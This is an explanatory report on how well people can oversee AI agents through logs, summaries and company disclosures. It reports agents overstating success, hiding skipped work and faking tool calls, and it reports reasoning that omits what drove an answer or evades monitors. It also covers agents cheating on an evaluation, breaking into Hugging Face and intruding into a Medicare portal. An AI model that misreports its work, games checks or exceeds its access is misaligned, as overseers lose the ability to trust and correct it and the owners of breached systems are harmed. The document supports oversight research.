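In another 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required agents to delegate work to subagents or prohibited it. Delegation helped agents cover more files. But when reviews remained incomplete despite delegation, agents failed to disclose the gap in 83 to 100 per cent of them, depending on the model. A lead agent receives its subagents' work through their reports, so delegation adds another boundary for information to cross. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from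 subagents to users without verifying them".

Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI traced false claims by its 2025 model o3 to training that rewarded work that looked successful, and then trained on impossible tasks, rewarding the model for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 94 per cent of their incomplete reviews. The training may still have had some effect, because admitting that a task is impossible differs from admitting to having skipped part of a feasible one.

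### False claims in everyday work

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents against the agents' records. Of these, 162 reports (37 per cent) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. Their figures from a later test on these reports imply that about a fifth of the claims they could settle were unfaithful.

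They also sorted 339 claims that the agent withdrew after a user challenged them. In 69 per cent of these, the agent had overstated its success. In the rest, it had misdescribed an observation, credited work to the wrong place or version, or given a faulty technical explanation.

In one case, an agent ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors, but filtered the output to show only lines containing the word "Checked". The agent saw only that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. It reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error. The filter had removed detail before the agent wrote its report, so even an accurate description of what it saw would have been incomplete.

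In another case, a subagent investigating silent audio suggested that one component might not be receiving any sound. The main agent reported this as the established cause, and the developer saw only that conclusion. This is an example of what March and Simon call uncertainty absorption, here between two programs.

A claim could enter this collection only if a user noticed something wrong, so the collection is a poor guide to the errors people miss. The sample of 435 reports avoids that problem, but Yang and colleagues did not ask human programmers to report on comparable work. People also make up reports, as Tom the steel salesman did, and the 37 per cent figure does not show whether agents do so more often.

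Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 coding sessions in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026). According to Smyth and colleagues, inaccurate self-reports made up 23 per cent of the episodes in that study in which agents had acted against what users wanted. This is not the percentage of all self-reports that were inaccurate. Tang and colleagues also warn that anyone measuring inaccurate self-reports may think an agent skipped a task when it made the edits outside the chat log.

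These percentages don't measure how often agents leave out actions that nobody requested, such as the billing agent's use of a stray password. Yang and colleagues checked the claims in reports, and Smyth and colleagues checked whether reports disclosed unread files. If the billing agent had truthfully written "I finished the task", its report could have passed both checks. How often agents omit such actions may matter more for oversight than how often they exaggerate.

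Yang and colleagues offer evidence that a model can read an agent's records well when its task is to check them. Their detector, which uses GPT-6 Astra, found 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims, and the human annotators judged 91 per cent of its alarms correct. But it starts from the claims in a report, so it does not check for anything the report leaves out.

These methods also assume that the transcript is genuine. If an agent fakes tool calls, a summary could match the transcript and still be false about what the agent did. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to run in isolation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on an evaluation. Smyth and colleagues report that METR examined about 1,300 transcripts and found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96.

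### Written reasoning is also a report

Many models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This is another text that the model produces, although it resembles a raw record of how the model reached its decision. The decision results from a very large number of numerical operations, and the chain of thought can express only part of them in words.

Smyth and colleagues cite research from 2023 and 2025, including *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by Yanda Chen and colleagues, in which models' explanations omitted what had driven their answers. Suppose a model would normally answer 15 to a maths problem, but answers 12 when a note attached to the problem gives that as the answer. If its reasoning contains only algebra, the reader will think the algebra led to 12. Newer models have since replaced the ones studied, but the research established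 that reasoning can look thorough and still omit the decisive influence.

Some products add a further boundary between the reasoning and the reader by summarising it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, it had a smaller model summarise the longer passages of reasoning. A Bengali account of the system card, বং-সময় সংবাদ's *ক্লড ওপাস 4 এবং ক্লড সনেট 4*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that about 5 per cent of passages were long enough to trigger this. Those passages could contain a much larger share of the text. If they averaged 20,000 words and the others 500, about two thirds of all the reasoning would reach users only as a summary. If models reason longest about hard problems, readers lose the most detail on those problems.

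In September 2026 OpenAI stated that GPT-6 Astra-class models could evade monitoring of their reasoning under adversarial conditions. The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Still, according to Gizmodo, the system card reports a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model's reasoning. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies extending its reported design until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

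### One number for a laboratory's work

An indicator can condense far more than one agent's log. In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype of its R&D Automation Index, which reduces the company's AI research and development to the share that its model Claude "leads". Raj's *AI is now building AI* and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describe the index's components.

1. Anthropic collected internal work records, including messages on Slack, its chat system.
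2. Its own models rated the work on a scale that the research group Epoch AI had developed. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.
3. Anthropic published the share of work that had reached AL4. This was 26 per cent in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

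More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured areas had reached AL5.

The percentage depends on how one weights the tasks. Suppose Claude leads 26 tasks out of 100. If each of those takes one hour and each of the others takes five, Claude leads 7 per cent of the hours, but it leads 64 per cent if the durations are reversed.

The boundary between AL3 and AL4 also combines how much the AI can do with how closely people direct it. Work would move from AL3 to AL4 if researchers stopped giving Claude step-by-step instructions, whether because it had become reliable or because they were busy. Both cases raise the index, but an overseer should respond to them differently.

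Errors by the rating models could also change the figure. Suppose they rated a tenth of the AL3 work as AL4 and made no mistakes in the other direction. With 90 per cent of the work at AL3 or above, a published 26 per cent would mean a true share of about 19 per cent. Such errors are plausible if the records include agents' own accounts of what they achieved. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI produced, and the lack of a standard method.

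People then condensed the index further. Ghaffary wrote in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude collaborates with staff on about 90 per cent of their work. That figure includes the work that Claude leads.

The index cannot show how much faster the laboratory is moving, and other indicators of the same laboratory give very different impressions.

| Indicator | Figure | What it leaves out |
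|---|---|---|
| Share of code that Claude writes | 80% | Whether anybody needed the code, and how long people took to review it |
| Share of R&D that Claude leads | 26% | The value of the work and the time it saved |
| Productivity by employees' own estimates | About 12 times as high as without AI | Work that waits for other people or for computers |
| Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Tasks that are hard to grade |

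The share of code comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, which adds that human review had become the bottleneck. The last two figures come from METR's investigation of Anthropic, published in November 2026 and reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The employees gave their estimates in interviews and informal Slack polls. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's caution that the faster growth might apply only to well-specified tasks.

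METR's investigation externally checked the pace of progress but not the 26 per cent figure, and neither figure can be calculated from the other. If the work Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude also speeds up work it does not lead, so the real effect could be larger.

Alongside the index, Anthropic published figures on how it monitors its agents. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor examined every action before it took effect. The monitor made more than a billion decisions in August and blocked about one action in 47,000. A separate system reviewed the transcripts afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week, of which about 50 reached a person.

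Business Today reports that one or two transcripts per thousand were flagged. That implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so a person saw roughly one in every one to two million. The number of blocked actions could be low because the agents rarely misbehaved or because the monitor missed most of their misbehaviour.

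## What do human overseers miss when they work from summaries?

About 50 transcripts a week reach a person at Anthropic, who still has to notice what is wrong with them. Likewise, even if the billing supervisor's page had mentioned the stray password, she might have skimmed past the line or read it without realising it mattered.

### Which records do developers read?

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 software developers, held in July and August 2025 and lasting about an hour each. All used coding agents at work at least weekly, and 12 used them daily. Thirteen had programmed for seven years or more, so they should be better at overseeing such agents than most people.

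The developers did much of their oversight before the agents started, by restricting what the agents could do and agreeing a plan with them. They paid less attention while the agents worked, rarely following the log of actions or the written reasoning, and most never looked for the reasoning at all. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is partly because the developers assigned small tasks that the agents finished quickly.

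Developers did most of their checking afterwards, and some were much more thorough than others. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system. Another looked at the plan and the result, and said of the rest, "I don't care what it does in between." The interviews revealed four shortcuts, which the last column of the table applies to the billing agents.

| Shortcut | What the developer looks at | What could get past it |
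|---|---|---|
| Treating the plan as a faithful account of the work | The plan agreed beforehand | The use of a password that the plan never mentioned |
| Treating passing tests as proof that the code is correct | Test results | The deletion of a test that failed |
| Spot-checking by eye | Names of functions, summaries of changes, diagrams | A database login that changed no code |
| Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas | Whether the work looks plausible | Anything only a specialist would question |

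Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair, since nobody can read everything. But the study relied on developers' own accounts of what they did and didn't measure how many faults they missed, so it can't show how much the shortcuts weaken oversight. Twelve of the 17 participants also worked for the same company as the researchers.

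### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce more material than a person can review, and ask for permission so often that people start approving requests without paying attention. People who no longer do the work themselves lose the skills they need to judge it. Lisanne Bainbridge described this loss of skill in 1983 as an irony of automation. As a machine does more of the work, its operator becomes less prepared to step in when it fails.

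This position paper draws on existing studies, some weaker than its argument requires. It cites the interviews with the 17 developers as evidence that the ability to oversee diminishes, but a single round of interviews cannot show a decline. Passi co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent. Other evidence comes from different activities, such as writing essays with a language model.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, also offer a framework without new data. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. An overseer can prevent harm by catching errors only if the errors are detectable, she can recognise them, and she has an effective way to intervene. Otherwise, an organisation may have only the illusion of control, because the person responsible for preventing harm cannot do so. By this standard, someone has to test whether a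 supervisor catches the faults, because evidence that she opened a report and felt sure of it does not show that her oversight worked.

### A passing check and a hidden defect

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied checks in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. Participants could read the code, run it with their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

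They fixed 28 (39 per cent) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a usable result. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 on those where they failed. Taking longer may have helped them find defects, but they must have spent some of the extra time repairing what they found.

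In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero, but the participant had to think of that test.

In 34 of the 43 failures, participants never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect (not all of these are among the 34 with high confidence). Most had made some further check, but often a generic one, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In five cases they had the evidence but misread it, and in the remaining four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

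The defect in each of these cases was in code that participants could read, so no information was strictly missing. But a pass-or-fail check summarises the code in at most one bit, and it gave the same result for correct code and for code with a silent defect. Many participants treated a pass as reason enough to stop looking.

The study gives only limited support to the claim that using agents erodes the ability to oversee them. It found no clear difference in the number of defects caught between people who often delegated work to agents and others, though its sample of 36 could have missed one. After participants had seen how their first three solutions performed, they fixed 51 per cent of silent defects, up from 28 per cent, though their confidence hardly changed. Neither result is much evidence about the effect of using agents for years.

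A further result suggests that vigilance fades quickly. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence. If it holds up, overseers of reliable agents may miss most faults, because most will follow a run of successes.

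### Logs, flowcharts and checklists

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) came closer to comparing logs with summaries in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, who supervised or checked an agent that uses a web browser.

In the first study, participants worked with the agent's ordinary record, which listed its steps alongside short summaries and screenshots. Many found it long and repetitive. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find a child's price and estimated it instead. Only three participants noticed.

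In another task, the participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart contained two. Reading more of the log would not have helped, because the log was wrong.

The second study tried three kinds of summary, each with links to relevant screenshots. Participants could always open the full record too. The times in the table include thinking aloud.

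| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers recognised | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Text with links to evidence | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and the flowchart emphasised the process most. Others said the summary offered supporting evidence, although some of them had not looked at every screenshot. A link to evidence can therefore increase trust even when people don't follow it.

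The checklist's lead is less certain than it looks in the table. Each kind of summary had its own questions, and some may have been harder than others. People using the checklist also went back to the full record most often (eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the text), which may explain some of the lead.

The third study made a fairer comparison by balancing the questions between the ordinary record and a new interface that added a linked checklist to that record. Each participant judged four answers with each interface, half of them wrong. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

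| Result | Ordinary record | Record with linked checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (out of 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73 to 77 per cent, but only because participants stopped rejecting correct answers. They caught the same number of wrong answers as before, though they took an average of 230 seconds instead of 271.

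The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary record, participants were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one, and that doubt could have prompted a second look. With the checklist, they were about equally sure in both cases, so doubt was no longer a sign of a wrong answer. A study of 12 people can't establish how large this effect is. A plausible explanation for it is that the researchers, who wrote the checklist by hand, followed the agent's own account even where it was wrong. If the agent falsely claimed to have met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick, which made the claim look as if it had been independently checked.

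A better display can still help people understand what an agent did. In a test of eight people, *AgentGUI* (2026) found that a structured view of long agent runs saved time and raised the share of questions participants answered correctly from 80 to 93 per cent. But the researchers supplied the questions, so participants knew what to look for. The billing supervisor could probably have found the database login if someone had asked her which systems the agents had entered, but nobody did.

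None of these experiments compared a group of overseers who saw only a log with a group who saw only a summary, so the evidence on what overseers miss with each format comes partly from other tasks.

### Errors of omission

People find omissions harder to notice than false statements, at least when they read a model's explanation of its answer. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to read one explanation each of a moral judgement about an illustrated scenario. The researchers had left some explanations intact and planted one kind of flaw in each of the others.

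| Explanation | Readers who reported an error | Trust in the model (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No planted flaw | 15.5% | 3.2 |
| An important step omitted | 39% | 2.9 |
| A contradiction | 69% | 2.3 |
| An invented detail | 66% | 2.2 |

The wording of the question may exaggerate the difference. Readers were asked whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error", and someone might notice an omission without calling it an error. But these readers could compare the explanation with the scenario itself. An overseer who has only a summary can't do that, so she would probably notice even fewer omissions.

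Readers' odds of reporting an error were about 39 per cent lower when the wording was confident than when it was neutral, but their stated trust in the model was the same. Stated trust is therefore a poor guide to how carefully someone has read.

Readers are also poor judges of which format helps them. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 people compared six ways of presenting a model's reasoning, which sometimes contained planted errors. They preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they detected and located errors better with plain step-by-step reasoning. The preferred formats also led to more false alarms. This result is consistent with the flowchart's poor results, but it may not apply to a log of 12,000 actions, which is too long to read in full, because the problems in the study averaged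 only about four steps.

### Can a summary change decisions without adding information?

A summary can influence readers even when they can see the original. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment in which people saw mock search results with or without an AI summary. The summary contained nothing beyond the headlines and snippets already on the page, and people spent about as long reading in both conditions. It still shifted their attitudes, apparently through the choice of which points to repeat. The result may not apply to overseers, because it concerns attitudes rather than decisions, and people searching the web have no duty to find faults.

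*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants were given a crucial piece of information and told that the AI advising them lacked it. They went along with the AI in 77.3 per cent of decisions when they saw no reasoning, 81.3 per cent when they saw brief reasoning and 81.7 per cent when they saw extensive reasoning. Agreeing was not necessarily a mistake, since the AI could still be right. But participants deferred to it more after seeing its reasoning, even though that reasoning could not have taken their own information into account. Whether the reasoning was brief or extensive made no real difference.

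### Attention as a channel

If the receiver sets a channel's capacity, as Beer held, then an overseer's attention limits how much she can learn from any record, and even a complete log conveys no information if nobody reads it.

At 240 words a minute, the billing supervisor could read 36 of the raw record's 3,000 pages in an hour. If the stray password appears on only one page and she picks pages at random, she has a 1.2 per cent chance of reaching that page. A summary that mentioned one such fault in ten would give her a better chance, provided she recognised the fault when she read about it. But if the summariser's instructions never lead it to mention passwords, she has no chance of finding the fault in the summary and would do better to spend the hour reading the record.

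Adding detail to a summary can also make an overseer less likely to see a fault. Suppose she can consider ten items carefully. If a ten-item page has a 60 per cent chance of including the fault, she has a 60 per cent chance of seeing it. A 200-item page might have a 95 per cent chance of including it, but if she picks ten items at random, her chance of seeing it falls below 5 per cent. The longer page is better only if something directs her to the right items, such as sorting them by how much harm they could do.

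Many companies rely on scarce human attention to evaluate their AI agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems, 74 per cent of which relied mainly on human evaluation. It also cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For the two systems to reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's cases and 29.6 per cent of the other's. Anyone who compared the systems by accuracy alone would miss this difference, which amounts to eight hours of reviewing a day if there are 1,000 cases a day and each review takes five minutes.

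Showing overseers a fault also doesn't ensure that they will correct it. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a study of different ways to supervise computer-using agents found that the method had more effect on how often people encountered problematic actions than on their ability to correct them.

### Missing information and unwarranted trust

A supervisor could miss a database login because her summary omits it, or because the summary lists it under a green tick and the words "access requirements met". More information would help in the first case. In the second, she already has the fact she needs, and further supporting detail might only make her more certain that all is well, as the linked checklist seems to have done.

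The experiments cannot show how common each problem is in practice. Half the answers in the final browser-agent test were wrong, and two thirds of the programming tasks began with defective code, so participants had reason to look hard for faults. Real detection rates may be lower, because overseers whose agents nearly always behave well have little reason to look as hard. But overseers may also check more carefully when the stakes are higher. One participant in the programming study admitted making less effort because the tasks seemed unimportant, and said they would have checked more if the work had mattered.

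## What reaches regulators and the public?

People outside a company that develops AI usually can't open the raw records, as the billing supervisor could have if she had thought to. They depend on what the company chooses or is legally required to disclose. This information crosses four main boundaries.

| Boundary | What crosses it | Who writes it | How often | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
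| Staff to board | Risk reports and requests for approval | Managers | The company decides | Anything managers think minor |
| Developer to outside evaluator | Access to records, models and staff | The evaluator writes its own findings | Continuously, or for a few months | Whatever the contract excludes, such as customer data |
| Developer to regulator | Model reports, risk summaries, incident reports | The developer | At a release, every few months, or after an incident | Anything the law does not ask for |
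| Developer to public | Safety frameworks, release reports, announcements | The developer | At a release, or when the company chooses | Trade secrets, security details, personal data |

A board has authority over the whole company but learns about its work mostly from managers. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe a 2017 study of corporate boards by Cullen and Brennan. The study distinguishes control, which combines observation with the ability to act directly, from oversight, which relies on indirect observation. It found that boards cannot do all three of control, monitoring and oversight.

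OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that reviews how the company develops and deploys models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval and can halt a release. These powers are what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority. The committee's real authority depends on what managers tell it, and outsiders rarely see those reports.

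### What the laws require

Regulators can set some of the terms on which developers report to them.

| Instrument | What the developer must provide | When | What it may withhold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems that people can understand, override and stop | Before the system goes on sale | Not applicable: this is a rule about design | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
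| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Reports to national authorities of serious incidents involving high-risk systems | Within 15 days of learning of the incident, 10 for a death, 2 for the most disruptive cases | The first report may be incomplete | Has little effect until the high-risk rules apply |
| EU Code of Practice | A report to the EU's AI Office on each of the riskiest general-purpose models | By release, with updates at least every six months for the most capable models | From the AI Office, only what national security law requires; the public may get a summary | Voluntary, in use since August 2025 |
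| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks and release reports; summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | Summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Trade secrets and security details in published documents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks; incident reports | Incidents within 72 hours | Trade secrets and security details in published documents | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

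The European dates for high-risk systems reflect a delay that lawmakers agreed in 2026. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones, so the billing agents might never come under Article 14.

Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that disclosure duties do not solve the problem of divided responsibility. In the billing case, one company trained the model, another sold the logging software, and a third left a working password in an old file. Each could describe its own part truthfully without anyone reporting that an agent might find the password and use it.

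### Redactions and omissions

Under SB 53, a developer that redacts a published document must describe the redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers can therefore see that something is missing, and the state can later ask for it. This comes close to Beer's condition that a simplification be deliberate and that people remember it as a limitation.

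But the rule covers only documents that the developer publishes. The developer sends its summaries of risks from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services in confidence, and it can leave something out of a summary without redacting anything. Suppose an internal assessment has chapters on weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade monitoring, and the summary covers only the first two. The rule would not require the developer to justify leaving out the third, because nothing was redacted.

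The EU's AI Office receives a fuller document, but the developer still writes it, so the AI Act also lets the European Commission demand further documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. In the United States, a group of State attorneys general (2026) asked OpenAI in August to preserve all potentially relevant material about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Nobody could check OpenAI's account later without that material, although preserving it does not disclose it.

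Illinois's SB 315 relies on audits instead. An auditor who reads only the developer's summary will miss what it leaves out, as any other reader would, so an audit's value depends on how much of the underlying record the auditor can see.

### When a complete record is not enough

Even with the whole record, a regulator may be unable to establish the fact on which a legal finding depends. Janssen's deal-room case showed that a log of permitted actions is not enough to determine whether confidential information leaked, and Janssen applies the same test to other questions a regulator might ask.

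A log may not show whether a human was able to intervene. For example, it might show that an agent sent a payment at 14:02 and that a supervisor had permission to stop it, but not whether she knew about the payment in time or how long she had to act.

A log may also fail to show whether an agent's authority was valid when the agent used it. The billing agent entered the customer database with a working password, so the database would record an ordinary, permitted login. Whether anyone had authorised that login depends on who issued the password, for what purpose, and whether they had since withdrawn permission. The log could list every action in the right order, with proof that nobody had altered it, and still contain none of these facts.

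Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Janssen argues that it does not, on its face, require the record to sort events into legal categories or show how they are related. A company could therefore meet the literal logging requirement and still have no evidence that the human oversight required by Article 14 was possible. Janssen also predicts that recording more events of the same kind will help less and less; for example, more login entries would not show who had authorised the first login.

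However, regulators can also read contracts and question the person who created the password, so a fact missing from the log is not necessarily lost. The gap is more serious when one agent passes a permission to another, because there may be no person who remembers it and no document that mentions it. Janssen's criterion also covers only yes-or-no findings about particular events, not questions such as whether a system treats one group of people worse than another over thousands of decisions.

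### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an unreleased model in an agent without the usual safeguards of its public products. Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* reports that the agent's task was to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the Australian state of Victoria. When it could not get the data from one public body, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme.

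The agent made the portal's server carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal files, listed others and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

This happened on 18 June in the United States, which was early on 19 June in Australia. The Australian public learned of it 97 days later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs most of the delay from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

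| Stage | Australian dates | Delay | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI's security team had documented it | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | Raw record to the developer's staff |
| Until OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | Developer to government agency |
| Until the prime minister's office and the security officials knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 days | Agency to the rest of government |
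| Until the prime minister announced it | 19 to 24 September | 5 days | Government to public |

The longest delay came before any report was written. OpenAI had the record from the start, but found the breach only in a later review of "billions" of test and training runs. Its agents were producing records faster than its staff could examine them. This violated Beer's second principle and caused the kind of lag that the fourth forbids.

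OpenAI also took a week to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported. Hugging Face had meanwhile detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, according to KQED. The Australian agency, however, learned of its breach only from OpenAI. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the agency's breach might have stayed undiscovered if his company had not written.

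The 29 days have a different explanation, because OpenAI knew about the breach by then. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he also said that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical people to contact. They emailed an address that the agency, Services Australia, kept for public tip-offs. About a week before that email, Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It is unclear whether Altman knew of the breach by then.

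Services Australia staff didn't notice the email until a daily inbox check almost 36 hours later. They started to validate it after the weekend and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber coordinator learned of it four days later.

### Would a deadline have helped?

A legal deadline would have shortened only part of the delay, because the reporting periods in California and New York start when the developer discovers an incident or determines that one has occurred. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, 54 days after it happened, a 15-day limit would have reduced the 83 days between the breach and the email to 69, and a 72-hour limit would have reduced them to 57. Such a deadline also gives developers little reason to search their records, because they have nothing to report until they find an incident.

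California's deadline would probably not have applied anyway. SB 53 covers incidents that involve death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An intrusion into a health statistics portal does not obviously fit any of these. A reporting threshold set too high hides incidents, just as the billing company's alert threshold hid the 40 customer records.

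Both OpenAI and Services Australia waited to be sure before they passed the warning on. Beer's Cybersyn, by contrast, was designed to pass a persistent warning up a level whether or not anyone could explain it. Under the EU's rule, a first incident report may be incomplete, so that an incident can also be reported before it is fully understood.

OpenAI says it has since changed its practice. Kwon told the hearing that it is "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*). He added that an alarm now sounds if a model in training uses the internet in a way it should not, and that OpenAI had reported a later intrusion to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. This is the company's own account of one case, but it suggests that much of the earlier delay was avoidable.

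Early warnings have a drawback too. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. If many such notices turn out to be trivial, the people who receive them may start checking them once a day, as Services Australia did with its inbox. Delay can do far more harm, though. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports a minister's estimate that the time between detecting a vulnerability and exploiting it has fallen from two and a half years to about 10 hours. OpenAI knew of the portal's flaw for about 70 times that long before telling the people who could fix it.

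### What the Australian public learned

A report's content can also change as it is passed on. OpenAI's email said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed credentials, such as passwords. Dinheiro Vivo wrote after the October hearing that the agent had viewed credentials. The newspaper may have been mistaken, or OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime. The agency needs the raw record to determine whether credentials were exposed, because it would have to replace any exposed passwords.

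The government commissioned a rapid review and on 10 November accepted all 18 of its recommendations, but it did not release the findings behind them, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Almost 100 pages of messages showing where the delays arose came out on 23 November, after a senator asked for them.

The third recommendation is that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese put it more strongly, telling reporters that the recommendations "include mandatory AI company reporting". He may have been describing what he intends to do, since his government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that there is no new duty or start date yet. The Standard's *Australia to mandate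 AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a reporting law and acknowledged that notifying was still at their discretion.

### Reasons for withholding

Security is the easiest reason to accept for withholding the method. A public description of how the agent entered the Medicare portal would have helped others do the same before Services Australia fixed the flaw. But this justifies keeping the method from the public only for a while, and it doesn't justify keeping it from the agency, which needed it.

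Trade secrets are harder to handle because the same fact can be commercially valuable and relevant to safety. If training had rewarded the agent for finding an answer by any means, that fact would help explain the breach, but it would also interest competitors who want to know how OpenAI trains its agents. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* quotes a person familiar with past evaluations who said this overlap leads to disputes and redactions. One answer is to show the information to an evaluator who is contractually barred from sharing it.

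Developers also have a duty to protect the people whose messages appear in their records. A regulator often doesn't need personal details. For example, it could learn that an agent opened 40 customer records with a password from an old file, without learning any customer's name. But leaving out personal details doesn't work when the harm is in the private material itself, as when an agent gives a customer dangerous medical advice.

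The last reason is that regulators could not use the full record if they had it. OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data for signs of misconduct, using 7,000 dedicated processors, which cost more than $500,000 a day, or over $180 million a year. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governments struggle to pay for the expertise needed to oversee agents. This is a good reason to send regulators summaries but a poor reason to deny them access to the underlying records, because a regulator can benefit from the right to inspect any part of a record even if it will only ever read a small sample.

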